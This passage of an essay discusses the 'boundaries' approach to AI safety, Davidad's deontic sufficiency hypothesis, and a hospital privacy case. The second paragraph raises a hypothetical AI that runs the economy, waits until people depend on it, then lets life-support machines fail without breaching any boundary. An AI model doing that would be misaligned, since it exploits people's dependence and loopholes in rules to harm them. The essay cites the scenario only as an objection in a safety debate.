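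Davidad is more ambitious. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which says roughly that people can understand a set of features of the future that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if kept near zero. He hopes that most of these features will be violations of boundaries. They serve mainly as prohibitions, because he aims to avoid catastrophe rather than to capture everything people value.

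A commenter on the compilation doubts that any finite list of rules could ensure this, and gives two examples. A surgeon helps a patient by cutting through her boundary. An AI system that ran the whole economy could wait until people had forgotten how to manage without it, then stop maintaining the machines that keep them alive, all without crossing anyone's boundary. The compilation's author replies that the patient consented, and that the AI would be stealing if it broke a promise to support people. Both replies are reasonable, but they add rules about consent and promises that the causal model doesn't contain.

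These objections count much more against the claim that a short list is enough than against having one. *Boundaries* describes the case of a nurse with HIV who was also a patient at the Finnish hospital where she worked. Her colleagues learned of her condition, and the hospital didn't renew her contract. Its access controls hadn't kept her colleagues out of her record, and the hospital couldn't tell from its logs who had read it. The European Court of Human Rights held that staff not involved in a patient's care must be unable to open that patient's record. The judges could reach that conclusion without deciding who owns a birth record or whether to flag a hidden file.
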